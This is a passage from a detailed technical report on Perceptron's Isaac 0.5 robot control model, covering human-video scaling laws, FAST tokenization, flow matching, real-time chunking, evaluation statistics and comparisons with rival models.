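Dyna calls its result the first true scaling law in robotics that relies entirely on human data, although *EgoScale* had reported one six months earlier. Neither study estimated how many hours of video would replace an hour of teleoperation. Generalist AI comes closer by using its scaling law to estimate how much more data a partner's task would need, but that law covers only manipulation recordings. The company concludes that robotics is no longer limited by data. At Chinese teleoperation prices, however, 270,000 hours would cost $20 million to $39 million, so most developers still have a reason to look for substitutes.

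*Open-HumanWAM* has the closest thing to an independent check of Perceptron's exchange rate between video and robot data. The researchers fine-tuned models with 0, 500 or 5,000 hours of egocentric pretraining on 5, 10, 25 or 50 demonstrations per task in a simulator, then tested them with different backgrounds and table textures. The model with no egocentric pretraining and 50 demonstrations did worse than the 500-hour model with 25 and the 5,000-hour model with 5. So 5,000 hours of video replaced at least nine tenths of the demonstrations.

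Increasing the egocentric video from 500 to 5,000 hours cut the number of demonstrations per task needed for that result from somewhere between 10 and 25 to 5 or fewer. This is at least a twofold reduction and may be fivefold or more, so Isaac's sixfold rate is possible but unconfirmed. Video helped less in scenes like those in the demonstrations. With 10 demonstrations per task, success in those scenes was 34.5% without egocentric video, 44.2% with 500 hours and 50.1% with 5,000.

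*Ego4WAM* found a similar reduction in the robot data needed to train a real robot to fold cloth. Cutting the robot demonstrations from 300 to 100 made the policy much worse, but adding 500 human demonstrations of the same task brought its success rate back to 80% in familiar conditions. With only 20 robot demonstrations, the human ones were no longer enough, but the robot reached 80% again when the researchers first trained the model on a broad mixture of human video and about 90 hours of recordings of other robot tasks. Sun and colleagues conclude that human data reduces the need for robot data but cannot fully replace it.

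The two projects got different results on variety. In *Open-HumanWAM*, success rose faster when the number of tasks and scenes grew along with the hours, partly because the small, narrow sets started from a lower score and both series ended with the same 5,000 hours. In *Ego4WAM*, expanding from 500 to 6,000 tasks improved some scores but made the robot worse at precise work. With 2,000 or 4,000 hours, more footage of common tasks was often better than a wider range. A million hours of general video could therefore be much more or much less useful to a parcel robot, depending on how many of them show people handling boxes.

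### Video without hand movements

Nearly all of this evidence is limited as support for Isaac because the other groups used different training data. They mostly used egocentric video, and most added estimates of the hand's movements, whereas Isaac's million hours are general video without robot commands. Isaac learns from this video partly by predicting percepts.

*Open-HumanWAM* compared models trained on the same 1,000 hours of egocentric video with different amounts of hand-movement data. A model that learned only to predict future frames later succeeded in 13.0% of simulated trials with new backgrounds. One that also learned to predict hand movements for about half of the video succeeded in 34.8%. Longer pretraining widened the gap, because the video-only model hardly improved.

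Sun and colleagues got nearly the opposite result in *Ego4WAM*. Trained without human data, their model succeeded in 3.2% of trials on RoboDojo's simulated tasks. Pretraining on 15,000 hours of video alone raised this to 9.5%. Training on 12,000 hours with hand movements, plus the 90 hours of robot data, raised it to only 6.4%. Doing both in turn raised it to 10.8%.

The amount of video may explain some of the disagreement, since *Ego4WAM* used 15 times as much. How the policy uses its predictions also matters. When Sun and colleagues gave the part that generates movements access to the predicted future as well as the present, the video-only model's success rate rose from 9.5% to 14.4%. *Open-HumanWAM* withheld the predicted future from that part in most experiments. Both projects' models predicted frames, so neither result shows how well predicting percepts would work. But *Ego4WAM* at least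 makes it plausible that video without commands can replace some robot data.

Other laboratories can now test Perceptron's law directly, because *Open-HumanWAM* has released its 50,000 hours of video with hand-movement labels. They could train models on varying amounts of that video and of public robot data, with and without the labels, and measure both action loss and task completion. This would cover only part of Perceptron's range, and only egocentric video, but anyone could inspect the data mixtures.

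### Why a model that needs 28 hours had 100,000

The 28 hours are the amount of teleoperation needed to reach a loss of 2.50, which Perceptron used as a reference point for comparing mixtures. Perceptron doesn't give the released model's loss. More robot data should lower the loss further. If each tenfold increase lowered it by 5%, as in the earlier example, going from 28 to 100,000 hours would reduce it from 2.50 to about 2.08. In *EgoScale*, a drop of about a third in prediction error accompanied a more than doubled completion score, so lowering the loss to 2.08 could greatly improve a robot's performance.

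The 100,000 hours also had to cover more than 35 robot systems. Twenty-eight hours split evenly among 35 robots would be 48 minutes each. Perceptron describes teleoperation as the data that ties the model's knowledge to a specific robot body and its commands. The 100,000 hours may include UMI data or recordings of robots acting on their own, since "robot experience" is a broader term than teleoperation.

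Results from *Open-HumanWAM* also suggest that robot data remains useful after a lot of human video. After fine-tuning, a model pretrained only on 50,000 hours of egocentric video succeeded in 69% of simulated trials with randomised scenes. A related model that had also learned from robot recordings reached 85%, though its design was different too. On real robots, adding 45,900 hours of human data to 14,600 hours of robot data raised success from 20.0% to 30.5% on tasks the model had not been trained on.

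A warehouse with a new arm mainly needs to know whether 28 hours of the arm's own recordings would be enough. Perceptron measured the loss on recordings kept out of training, but doesn't say in the model card whether Isaac had trained on other recordings of the same robots. If it had, the result shows how well Isaac predicts new movements of robots it has already seen, and a new arm with different joints and cameras could need more data.

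*EgoScale* suggests that human video can replace some robot data. After pretraining on human video, Zheng and colleagues added about 50 hours of human demonstrations and only four hours of robot recordings, filmed from matching viewpoints. The robot then learned to fold a shirt from a single robot demonstration and 100 human ones, succeeding 88% of the time. With one robot demonstration per bottle, it succeeded at unscrewing bottles 55% of the time. Models that skipped either earlier stage failed. The method also helped a Unitree G1, a humanoid with shorter arms and three-fingered hands, but only after the researchers included recordings from that robot in training.

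A few hours of recordings from a new robot can therefore teach a model a lot if it has already learned from a large amount of suitable human data. But *EgoScale*'s four hours covered 344 tasks, with about five robot demonstrations of each. A warehouse that recorded 28 hours of one operator lifting identical boxes would have seven times as much data but much less variety.

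## How the model turns what it sees into movement

Isaac 0.5 can control a robot in two ways, both of which start from the same sparse backbone. It can output a movement as a series of discrete symbols, much as it outputs words, or generate the commands directly as continuous numbers. Many recent models train on both, because symbols speed up training and continuous numbers let the robot act faster.

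### Writing a movement as symbols

The simplest method, used by RT-2 and OpenVLA, divides the range of each number in a command into 256 steps and uses one symbol per number. A two-armed robot that needs 14 numbers per command and takes 50 commands a second would use 700 symbols for each second of movement.

The network also learns very little from most of those symbols. At 50 commands a second, a joint barely moves between commands, so the network can predict most symbols by copying earlier ones. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the problem with a small network that had to draw a smooth curve through four points. The network did well when the curve had few time steps, but its error rose steeply as the number increased towards 800, until the network just repeated the first value.

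Their tokenizer, FAST, compresses the movement first. It uses the discrete cosine transform, which is also part of JPEG image compression, to describe a movement as a sum of waves. If a joint receives the commands x₀ to x_{N−1}, the amount of wave k is

X_k = c_k Σ xₙ cos(π(n + ½)k / N)

where c₀ = √(1/N) and c_k = √(2/N) for every other k. Wave 0 gives the average position, the next few give the overall shape of the movement, and the highest ones capture sudden jerks.

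Suppose one joint of the parcel robot swings smoothly through eight commands. FAST first rescales the commands so that −1 to 1 covers nearly all the values in the training data. With invented numbers:

| Step | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Rescaled commands | −0.60, −0.50, −0.30, −0.05, 0.25, 0.50, 0.70, 0.80 |
| Frequency transform | 0.283, −1.437, 0, 0.011, 0, −0.003, 0, 0.011 |
| Multiply by 10 and round | 3, −14, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

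Two numbers now describe the whole swing. FAST does this for every joint and puts the results in one list, with the lowest frequencies of all the joints first. It then shortens the list with byte-pair encoding, a method that language models use for text. Each pair of neighbouring entries that often occurs in the training data gets its own symbol, and that symbol can become part of a longer pattern, so a run of zeros soon shrinks to a single symbol.

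Pertsch and colleagues measured the effect on one-second chunks from four datasets:

| Dataset | Numbers per command | Commands a second | Symbols without compression | Symbols with FAST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BridgeV2 | 7 | 5 | 35 | 20 |
| DROID | 7 | 15 | 105 | 29 |
| Clearing a table | 7 | 20 | 140 | 28 |
| Folding shirts | 14 | 50 | 700 | 53 |

At the higher command rates, FAST needs about 30 symbols per arm to represent a second of movement. Policies trained with FAST learned to clear tables and fold shirts, while policies trained on uncompressed symbols made no progress on either task.

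Rounding is the only step that loses information. Reversing the steps in the example gives commands within 0.024 of the originals. On a joint with a 90-degree range, an error of 0.024 is about one degree, which moves the end of a 60-centimetre arm by about a centimetre. Finer rounding would reduce the error but require more symbols.

Isaac has 2,048 FAST symbols, in a separate vocabulary from the one it uses for text. That is twice as many as Pertsch and colleagues used for individual datasets, which leaves room for more merged patterns. They also released a universal version of FAST, trained on about a million chunks from many robots, that worked nearly as well as the versions specialised for individual datasets. Perceptron included a FAST processor in its upload but does not say whether it is the universal version or the company's own.

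Symbols are slow to produce because the network generates them one at a time. On a desktop graphics card, π0 with FAST needed about 750 milliseconds for a one-second chunk, while the ordinary π0 needed 100. Isaac has a similar problem. If it uses about 3 billion parameters per symbol at 16 bits each, a computer that reads 250 gigabytes a second needs 24 milliseconds per symbol, or 0.7 seconds for 30 symbols.

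### Generating a movement from noise

For continuous control, Isaac uses flow matching, which turns random numbers into a movement step by step. During training, software takes a recorded action chunk a and an equally long list of random numbers ε. It then picks a value of t between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

a_t = t·a + (1 − t)·ε

The network receives this mixture, the value of t and the backbone's output h. It has to predict the direction from the noise to the recorded movement, so training minimises

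L_flow = E ‖ v(a_t, t, h) − (a − ε) ‖²

where v is the network's prediction. If a recorded command is 0.6 and the noise is −0.4, the mixture at t = 0.25 is −0.15 and the correct answer is 1.0.

To control a robot, the software starts from fresh noise and repeatedly adds a fraction of the direction the model predicts. If the noise is −0.4 and the model correctly predicts a direction of 1.0 at every step, ten steps of 0.1 bring the value to 0.6.

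Real predictions change along the way, which helps when several movements would work. Suppose a post stands between the arm and the parcel, and half the operators went around it to the left (−1) and half to the right (+1). A network that learned to output the average would steer into the post. A flow-matching network also predicts the middle at first, because pure noise contains no information about which side to take. But if the value has drifted to 0.3 by t = 0.5, it is about 3.3 times as likely to have come from a recording that went right as from one that went left, so the network steers right. Other starting noise leads the arm to the left.

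The early, noisy steps therefore determine the overall path. X Square Robot's *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026), which covers an open model with 4 billion parameters, describes two ways to emphasise them. Training picks low values of t more often, as it did for π0, and multiplies the squared error by (1 − t)². In simulated tasks, this weighting raised the best success rate from 90.3% to 96.5%.

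Perceptron divides the work in Isaac between a "Flow expert" and a diffusion transformer, a network that turns noise into data. The diffusion transformer has 36 blocks, which are similar to the backbone's layers. Perceptron says the backbone's output guides both parts, but doesn't say what each part does, how large it is or how many steps it takes.

In π0, the equivalent part has 300 million parameters and uses the backbone's intermediate results layer by layer. If Isaac's backbone has 40 layers, like the Qwen models it resembles, Isaac must do this somewhat differently, because 36 blocks can't be matched one-to-one with 40 layers.

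This division saves time because the large backbone processes the images once per chunk and only the smaller part runs repeatedly. Wall-OSS-0.5 takes ten steps per chunk and still produces 15 to 21 chunks a second on one graphics card, depending on the image resolution.

### Why developers train on both

Training a model only on continuous control, as π0 was, can damage what its backbone has learned about images and language. Training works backwards from the error and calculates a correction for every parameter that contributed to it. These corrections, called the gradient, pass into the backbone from the part that generates movements. That part starts with random parameters, which shape the corrections the backbone receives early in training. When researchers told π0 to put a spoon in a bin, it picked up a piece of rubbish instead.

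Physical Intelligence changed the order of training for π0.5. It first trained the backbone to predict FAST symbols, which suit the backbone because it already predicts the next token. It later added the flow-matching part and trained the two together. At run time, π0.5 uses the flow-matching part's fast continuous output.

*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) combines the two stages into one. The backbone learns from FAST symbols and ordinary image-and-text data while the action part learns through flow matching. The action part uses the backbone's output, but its gradient does not flow back into the backbone. The researchers call this knowledge insulation. They also prevent the symbols and the continuous commands from attending to each other, since each encodes the action that the other is meant to predict.

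The method trained about as quickly as FAST alone, while π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to clear a table equally well. It also followed instructions better than π0. Training on both outputs takes about 20% more computation per step, but the reduction in steps saves far more. On tasks based on the DROID dataset, the insulated model scored 0.55, π0 0.49 and π0 with FAST 0.45. Each score has a margin of error of 0.09, so the ranking could be due to chance.

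Freezing the backbone completely would also protect it, but a model with a frozen backbone scored 0% at folding shirts. Driess and colleagues conclude that blocking the gradient makes sense only if the backbone learns about actions in some other way.

### Should the action part train the backbone?

X Square Robot disagrees with Physical Intelligence about blocking the gradient. The company trained Wall-OSS-0.5 on symbols, continuous movements and image-and-text data together, and let every gradient reach the backbone. It calls the symbols a "gradient bridge" because they drive most of the backbone's adaptation to control. After the early stage of training, flow matching contributed only about 5% of the backbone's updates.

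In *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the two choices separately. They trained a reconstruction of π0.5 and another open model, MolmoAct2, with and without FAST symbols, and with the gradient blocked or allowed through. The table combines their results with X Square Robot's. Scores are average task progress in percent, with credit for partly finished tasks.

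| Symbols in training | Action part's gradient | Wall-OSS-0.5, real robots | π0.5 reconstruction, simulation | MolmoAct2, simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Reaches backbone | 57.0 | 30.7 | 24.3 |
| Yes | Blocked | 31.9 | 19.5 | 22.0 |
| No | Reaches backbone | 36.6 | 32.9 | 36.5 |
| No | Blocked | Not tested | 10.3 | 14.5 |

In every comparison, the model did better when the gradient reached the backbone, though MolmoAct2 with symbols gained only 2.3 points. When the gradient did reach the backbone, Wall-OSS-0.5 did better by 20 points with symbols, but the other models did worse by 2 and 12 points.

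The type of symbol may be part of the reason. *ActionPiece* (2026) explains that FAST always uses the same waves, whereas newer tokenizers learn how to compress movements. X Square Robot's tokenizer also learns to link movements with what the cameras show. When the company trained Wall-OSS-0.5 with FAST instead, average progress on four real tasks fell from 48.1% to 29.3%. Isaac uses FAST, so it may benefit less from its symbols than Wall-OSS-0.5 does.

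Driess and colleagues may still be right about language. Their model without insulation cleared tables well when trained on one robot, but it did worse when trained on many and had trouble following instructions in an unfamiliar kitchen. They also found that adding image-and-text data could restore much of that ability, even without insulation. X Square Robot measured little difference in visual question answering between its training methods, but the finished Wall-OSS-0.5 scored 15 points below its original backbone on one general test of visual questions and almost 22 points above it at locating objects for a robot to handle.

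The order of training matters as well. Hancock and colleagues also trained driving models and measured how much of a simulated route each one completed. When both parts started training together and the backbone learned from symbols, letting the gradient through raised completion from 60% to 70%. When the backbone trained first, as in π0.5, letting it through made no difference (65% either way). They trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

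Sources disagree even on whether π0.5 blocks the gradient. Hancock and colleagues list it among the models that do, but *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) says the original π0.5 lets the gradient through, while a later version and π0.6 block it.

Perceptron trained Isaac on video and robot actions together from the start, an approach closer to Wall-OSS-0.5 and the one-stage method of Driess and colleagues than to π0.5. Perceptron doesn't state on the model card whether the Flow expert's gradient reaches the backbone. The published training code should show this, because blocking a gradient requires an explicit instruction. A team fine-tuning Isaac could then try both settings on its own robot.

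### Computing the next chunk while the arm moves

Even a fast model needs time to produce a chunk. Chef Robotics reports that one pass through a model with billions of parameters takes 50 to 135 milliseconds on a recent graphics card, but its robot arm needs a new command every 33 milliseconds. With chunks, the arm can carry out one while the computer prepares the next. The company found that this made the arm shake, because each new chunk started from a slightly different position and sometimes after a brief freeze.

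Real-time chunking deals with this by making each new chunk continue from the commands the arm is already executing. The following numbers are illustrative and are not Isaac's. An arm takes 50 commands a second, a chunk has 50 commands, and computing one takes 200 milliseconds. While the computer works, the arm carries out

0.2 seconds × 50 commands a second = 10 commands

Suppose the computer starts computing chunk B when the arm has finished command 20 of chunk A, and the arm carries out A's commands 21 to 30 before B is ready. The first ten commands of B cover that same period, so the model has to treat them as already decided and plan the other 40 to follow smoothly from them. The arm then goes straight from A's command 30 to B's command 11.

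If the model planned chunk B independently of chunk A, B might start with the gripper three centimetres from where A left it. The arm would have to cover that distance in a single 20-millisecond command, moving at 1.5 metres a second. The arm could instead stop and wait for each chunk, but it would stand still for a sixth of the time.

Overlapping the chunks also shortens the robot's reaction time. Suppose a parcel slips just after the camera takes a picture. An arm that finishes all 50 commands before looking again would need 1.4 seconds to respond: 0.2 to compute the current chunk, 1.0 to carry it out and 0.2 to compute the next. If the computer starts computing a new chunk as soon as it has computed the last one, the response takes at most 0.4 seconds.

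Developers can force the chunks to match while the robot is running or train the model to match them. In training, software usually picks a random delay, gives the model that many correct commands without noise, and measures the error only on the rest. AlphaNeural's *pi0.5 folding*, a listing for a version of π0.5 trained this way, specifies a chunk of 30 commands and a maximum delay of ten, so up to a third of each chunk may already be fixed.

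Perceptron trained Isaac for real-time chunking, in which the model plans each chunk from the latest observation and the commands already issued. The card doesn't list a chunk length, control rate or delay, so "real-time" could mean anything from quick corrections of a slipping grip to smooth but slow movement. The delay also depends on the user's equipment, including any network between the robot and the computer. In the example, a network delay of 60 milliseconds would raise the number of fixed commands from 10 to 13.

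### Previous actions and mistakes

Isaac takes its own previous actions as input, along with observations from one to three moments. In Perceptron's August comparison of nine models, no other model received previous actions. They help join chunks and can also indicate whether the robot is holding something. If the gripper's fingers are eight centimetres apart, the robot may be holding a parcel, or the gripper may just be open. But if the last command was to close completely, something is probably between the fingers.

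A policy that receives its previous actions as input can also reduce its training error by repeating them and relying less on the camera, because a good command is usually close to the last one. An arm that has paused might then stay paused. X Square Robot reduces similar problems in Wall-OSS-0.5 by removing recordings of idle robots and by randomly hiding or altering the robot's measured position during training. Perceptron doesn't mention any such measures on the card.

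Perceptron's comparison also has a "mistake modeling" column, with a "Yes" only for Isaac and Physical Intelligence's π0.7. The company doesn't define the term, but it probably refers to a familiar weakness of imitation learning. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025) explains that small errors add up until the robot reaches a situation its training data did not include. If each chunk had a 1% chance of causing this, about 45% of 60-chunk tasks would go wrong at least once. Demonstrations without mistakes don't show the robot how to recover from them.

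Perceptron might have labelled failed attempts so that the model could learn their consequences without copying them. It might also have added recordings of people correcting mistakes, or trained Isaac to report when a task is going wrong. Warehouse staff preparing their own recordings would need to know which approach Perceptron used, or they might delete every attempt in which the operator dropped a parcel.

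## What Perceptron tested, and what the results can show

Perceptron says it evaluated the same Isaac checkpoints on video understanding, spatial grounding, held-out action prediction and closed-loop robot control. This is a good choice because training a network to move a robot can make it worse at answering questions about pictures, as happened with Wall-OSS-0.5. A company could hide that loss by testing one version on video and another on a robot.

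The text of the model card gives no benchmark scores, trial counts or robot success rates. These may be in the technical report that Perceptron lists among the released files, but searches for the model by name find neither that report nor any article that quotes results from it.

### Perception scores plotted against computation

Perceptron charts Isaac's perception scores against the computation needed to run the model, measured in TFLOP (trillions of arithmetic operations). A network performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token. If Isaac has about 3 billion active parameters, like the Qwen models it resembles, it would need about 60 TFLOP to process a video clip of 10,000 tokens. An ordinary network with 36 billion parameters would need about 720 TFLOP.

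The caption says that "up and to the left is better", meaning a higher score for less computation. A result is on the frontier if no other model in the chart does at least as well on both measures and better on one. Otherwise it is dominated. An example with invented numbers:

| Model | Score | TFLOP | On the frontier? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50 | 2 | Yes, nothing is cheaper |
| B | 76 | 60 | Yes, A is cheaper but scores less |
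| C | 74 | 200 | No, B scores more and is cheaper |
| D | 80 | 700 | Yes, nothing scores more |

Model A is on the frontier despite its poor score because it is the cheapest. So a place on the frontier means that Isaac is efficient for its score, but other models may still be more accurate. Perceptron circles the Isaac results that are on the frontier, which suggests that other Isaac results are not.

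The frontier also depends on which models Perceptron put in the chart. If B were missing from the example, C would be on the frontier. The card's text doesn't name the benchmarks or the rival models.

The scores are relative to "the best comparator in each family", where a family is probably a group of similar benchmarks but could be a group of related models. If the scale is a ratio, a model with 0.95 could have scored 76 points against a rival's 80, or 19 against 20, and a model that scored 19 would be useless for most jobs.

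Counting operations favours a mixture of experts like Isaac because the count leaves out memory. An ordinary network with 3 billion parameters would need about the same number of operations per token but a twelfth of the memory. A chart of scores against response time on a named graphics card would be more useful to a warehouse operator choosing a computer.

For spatial grounding, Isaac returns normalised coordinates, which give a position as a fraction of the picture's width and height. In a picture 640 pixels wide, an error of 0.01 is 6.4 pixels. With the camera from the earlier example (f = 600), that error is about one centimetre on a parcel a metre away, which is accurate enough for many grasps.

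But many pointing tests accept any point on the right object. A parcel 30 centimetres wide would cover 180 pixels in that picture, so a point near its edge would count as correct even if a gripper closing there would knock the parcel over. A good grounding score would mean Isaac can find the parcel, but the robot would still need a way to choose where to grip it.

### From predicted commands to finished tasks

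Perceptron used action prediction on held-out data as the measure for its scaling law, and the only value it gives in the text is the reference loss of 2.50.

Every prediction in this test starts from a situation the operator created. If the model steers the gripper too far left, the next picture still shows the gripper where the operator put it, so the model never has to correct its own mistakes as it would on a real robot. The loss also depends on how a model represents movements. An error measured on Isaac's 2,048 FAST symbols can't be compared with the squared error of a model that outputs continuous numbers, so even a published figure couldn't be used to rank Isaac against most of its rivals.

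Closed-loop tests avoid both problems because they count finished tasks. Of Perceptron's tests, these matter most to anyone who wants to use the model on a robot, but Perceptron gives the least detail about them in the card. It doesn't name the robots or tasks there, or say whether the robots were real or simulated.

That last detail can change the result completely. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of writing a robot's commands. A relative command gives the gripper's change in position since the start of the action chunk, while a delta command gives the change since the previous command. On LIBERO's simulated tasks, pretrained policies with delta commands succeeded in 82% to 85% of trials, about as often as those with relative commands. On a real Franka arm, the policies with delta commands jittered in place and completed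 no tasks.

Physical Intelligence published much more useful results for π0.5. In tests that asked a robot to move particular objects, it measured how often the robot went for the right object and how often it completed the task:

| Training data | Familiar objects: right object | Familiar objects: success | New objects: right object | New objects: success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 86% | 83% | 94% | 94% |
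| Without web data | 86% | 82% | 80% | 74% |
| Without one set of data from other robots | 74% | 67% | 67% | 49% |
| Without another such set | 66% | 57% | 33% | 31% |

The full model seldom failed once it had chosen the right object, so handling objects better would have helped less than understanding the instruction better. The other rows show what each kind of data contributed. Web data made almost no difference with familiar objects but added 20 points with new ones. Perceptron could answer many of the doubts about its million hours of video with a similar table for Isaac.

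### A comparison of features, not performance

Perceptron compares Isaac with seven other models on the September card. Only Isaac has a "Yes" for training with real-time chunking, for taking in previous actions and for "mistake modeling". The other columns are:

| Model | Marked as open source | Has a Flow expert | Learned from video outside robotics | Moments observed at once | Source of robot data |
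| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isaac 0.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 to 3 | 35 embodiments |
| π0.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | About 7 robots |
| Qwen-VLA | No | Yes | Yes | 1 or more | About 10 robots |
| LingBot-VLA | Yes | Yes | No | 1 | 9 robots |
| MolmoAct2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | About 5 embodiments |
| SmolVLA | Yes | Yes | No | 1 | 1 embodiment |
| Octo | Yes | No | No | 2 | 25 datasets |
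| OpenVLA | Yes | No | No | 1 | Not reported |

None of these columns measures how well a model works. Hancock and colleagues trained four versions of the open model MolmoAct2. All four would have the same entries in Perceptron's table, but their average progress on simulated tasks ranged from 14.5% to 36.5%.

Some entries are also hard to compare. Octo's 25 datasets could come from many robots or a few, and the table doesn't list hours for any model. The "No" for real-time chunking under π0.5 is correct for the original model, but developers have since trained a version with it.

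Isaac is alone in the mistake-modeling column only because Perceptron removed Physical Intelligence's π0.7 after August. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents that model as a "steerable generalist" with emergent capabilities, meaning abilities that developers did not train directly. It came out in April, four months before Isaac 0.5.

Perceptron may have left π0.7 out of the September table because the table compares Isaac with "open models" and π0.7 is closed. But the table still includes Qwen-VLA, which Perceptron marks as not open source.

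### Whether Isaac was the first of its kind

Perceptron writes that, to its knowledge, Isaac 0.5 is the first open model "operating at the frontier" of video understanding, embodied reasoning and robot control. Embodied reasoning means reasoning about physical scenes, such as working out which parcel to move to reach the one beneath it.

Isaac was not the first single model to combine these abilities. *ACE-Brain-0.5*, published in July 2026, describes a model that perceives space, plans long tasks, navigates, handles objects and monitors whether its actions are working. Its developers tested it on more than fifteen benchmarks and report that it consistently outperformed earlier models and models trained for a single task. Tencent's open Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA also came out before Isaac.

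Perceptron's claim therefore depends on what "frontier" means. If it means the best results available, Perceptron would need leading scores for all three abilities. The perception chart might provide them for video, but the card doesn't list embodied reasoning as a separate test and gives no score for robot control. If "frontier" means what it does in the chart, a model could qualify by being cheap to run, which would be a much smaller achievement. The claim might be true in either sense, but the card's text doesn't establish it.

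### What a convincing robot test needs

A person running a robot test can influence the result without meaning to. Someone who knows that the next trial is for the company's new model might set the parcel down at a slightly easier angle or wait a little longer before declaring a failure.

Wang and colleagues designed a blinded procedure to prevent this. Software randomly divides the models into groups, typically of four to eight, and gives each model an alias. It then shuffles all the trials for a task into one queue. The operator runs the trials in order and records success or failure without knowing which model is running. Breaks between groups reduce fatigue. The same person runs each trial and records its outcome, so having a second judge watch the video would make the procedure stricter.

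Perceptron tested each model ten times on each of four tasks: stacking bowls, putting objects in a drawer, wiping a board and spraying a plant. Each step earned points. The drawer task was worth five, for opening the drawer, placing three objects and closing it. Scoring steps gives more information than pass or fail, but ten trials are very few. A robot that succeeds in seven out of ten could have a true success rate from 35% to 93%.

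Nvidia calculates the same kind of range for larger tests. If a robot succeeds in 90% of 70 trials, its true success rate is between 80.5% and 95.9%, with 95% confidence. With 1,030 trials, the margin is about two percentage points either way. Nvidia also says that most published benchmarks have too few trials to compare two policies reliably.

Even a large test can fail to show which of two models is better when their scores are close. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) reports that the company's open model succeeded in 46.2% of 1,200 simulated trials on Nvidia's RoboLab-120, compared with 42.9% for the rival model FLUX 3 Action. If both models had 1,200 independent trials, each rate has a margin of error of nearly three percentage points, so the gap could be due to chance.

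Suppose Isaac's true success rate on the parcel robot is 90% and a smaller model's is 80%. A test would need about 200 trials per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. At two minutes a trial, the comparison would take a little over 13 hours, which a company could easily manage. Both models would need to be fine-tuned on the same demonstrations, and the trials should include parcels and layouts that those demonstrations did not cover.

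How much fine-tuning Isaac needs also matters, because most customers will adapt it to their own robot. By comparison, eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast* reports that Generalist AI's GEN-1.5 succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten tasks after a single demonstration, and 83% after brief training on five minutes of data. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* acknowledges that the tasks were simple and short. Perceptron's card gives no such figures for Isaac.

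### More robots can make a model worse

Isaac's 35 embodiments are the most striking entry in Perceptron's table, but it would take a test to show that they help. Wang and colleagues pretrained a model on progressively larger mixtures of robot data, starting with selected parts of the Open X-Embodiment collection, then fine-tuned it on a few demonstrations of each simulated task.

| Pretraining data | Success on LIBERO | Success on RoboCasa |
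| --- | --- | --- |
| No robot data | 66.9% | 45.1% |
| Open X-Embodiment | 77.3% | 54.7% |
| The same, plus more real robots | 73.8% | 48.8% |
| The same, plus simulated robots | 72.1% | 49.6% |
| The same, plus recordings of joint commands | 75.1% | 50.0% |

Every mixture was better than no pretraining, but the smallest was best. This is called negative transfer, which means that what a model learns from one robot interferes with what it needs for another. The LIBERO column shows results for models whose vision-language part stayed frozen during fine-tuning. When that part could change, the smallest mixture was still best by about two points. On the real arm, adding simulated robots made performance worse on three of the four tasks.

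The format of a model's commands can affect this too. When Wang and colleagues expressed positions relative to the gripper, pretraining on the full mixture raised success on LIBERO by about 2.5 points, again with the vision-language part unfrozen, but the same pretraining lowered success slightly when they used a fixed frame of reference. Perceptron doesn't explain on the card how it made the commands of its 35 robot systems compatible.

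Isaac may show less negative transfer because it is more than ten times the size of their model, which had about 2.7 billion parameters. The length of training may also explain part of their result. Their standard run had 240,000 steps with 256 examples each, or about 61 million examples, while the largest mixture contained about 180 million. If every mixture got the same number of steps, adding robots left less training for each one. Perceptron could check Isaac for negative transfer by training three smaller versions on 5, 15 and 35 embodiments, with the same hours for each robot, and testing them all on the same arm.

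### No independent results so far

Searches by name had found no independent test of Isaac 0.5 by early December 2026, more than three months after its release. Two recent benchmarks would be obvious places to look for one.

One benchmark is RoboDojo, whose simulated tasks cover generalisation, precision, long tasks, memory and open-ended instructions. *RoboDojo* (2026), the paper that introduced it, also describes a real-robot benchmark and rules against gaming the results. *XPolicyLab* (2026) reports the simulation leaderboard as of 4 August, three weeks before Isaac came out. The best policy completed 14.88% of its trials, compared with 13.93% for Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and 8.80% for Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA. The leaderboard ranks policies by a separate score that gives credit for partial progress, so π0.5 ranked above InternVLA-A1.5 even though InternVLA-A1.5 completed slightly more tasks.

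Such low success rates leave Isaac plenty of room to score higher than other policies. XPolicyLab, the software that connects policies to the benchmark, runs each policy in a separate process from the simulator because large models often need incompatible software. That should suit Isaac, which needs particular versions of its own code and comes with a policy server.

The other benchmark tests a different kind of system. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs, on simulated robots. The agents could control a robot directly, write a program to control it or train a policy. The exam has 1,156 tasks on 47 robots. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest agent, solved 34% of a core set of 456 hard tasks. The exam did not test Isaac.

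The exam's design would still be useful for testing Isaac. In its standard setting, the simulation pauses while the agent thinks. On 54 tasks that also had a version without pauses, GPT-6 Astra solved 23 with pauses and 17 without, and Gemini 4 Argon's total fell from 15 to 5. A simulator that waits for Isaac to compute each action chunk would hide any delay. A test of Perceptron's claim of real-time control would have to keep the parcels moving while the model computes.

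## September to December 2026: rival models and robots at work in factories and warehouses

Searches by name find no public reports of anyone using Isaac 0.5 by early December 2026, including any deployment, fine-tuned version or research that builds on it. They also find no update from Perceptron after the model card of 8 September.

Some companies may be using the model privately. The licence doesn't require them to tell anyone, and a warehouse running a trial would have little reason to. But public interest was low from the start. On 28 August, Perceptron's Hugging Face page for the model had 23 likes, and the only entry in its community section was an upload request from Perceptron itself. The model had 463 downloads by 8 September, far fewer than EgoHand, an Nvidia model that reconstructs hand movements from video. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports more than 40,000 downloads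 of EgoHand in its first two weeks. EgoHand does a much narrower job and is probably easier to run.

Isaac's size and its need for Perceptron's own version of the software probably put people off. Developers also soon had other open models to try.

### Open models that predict video

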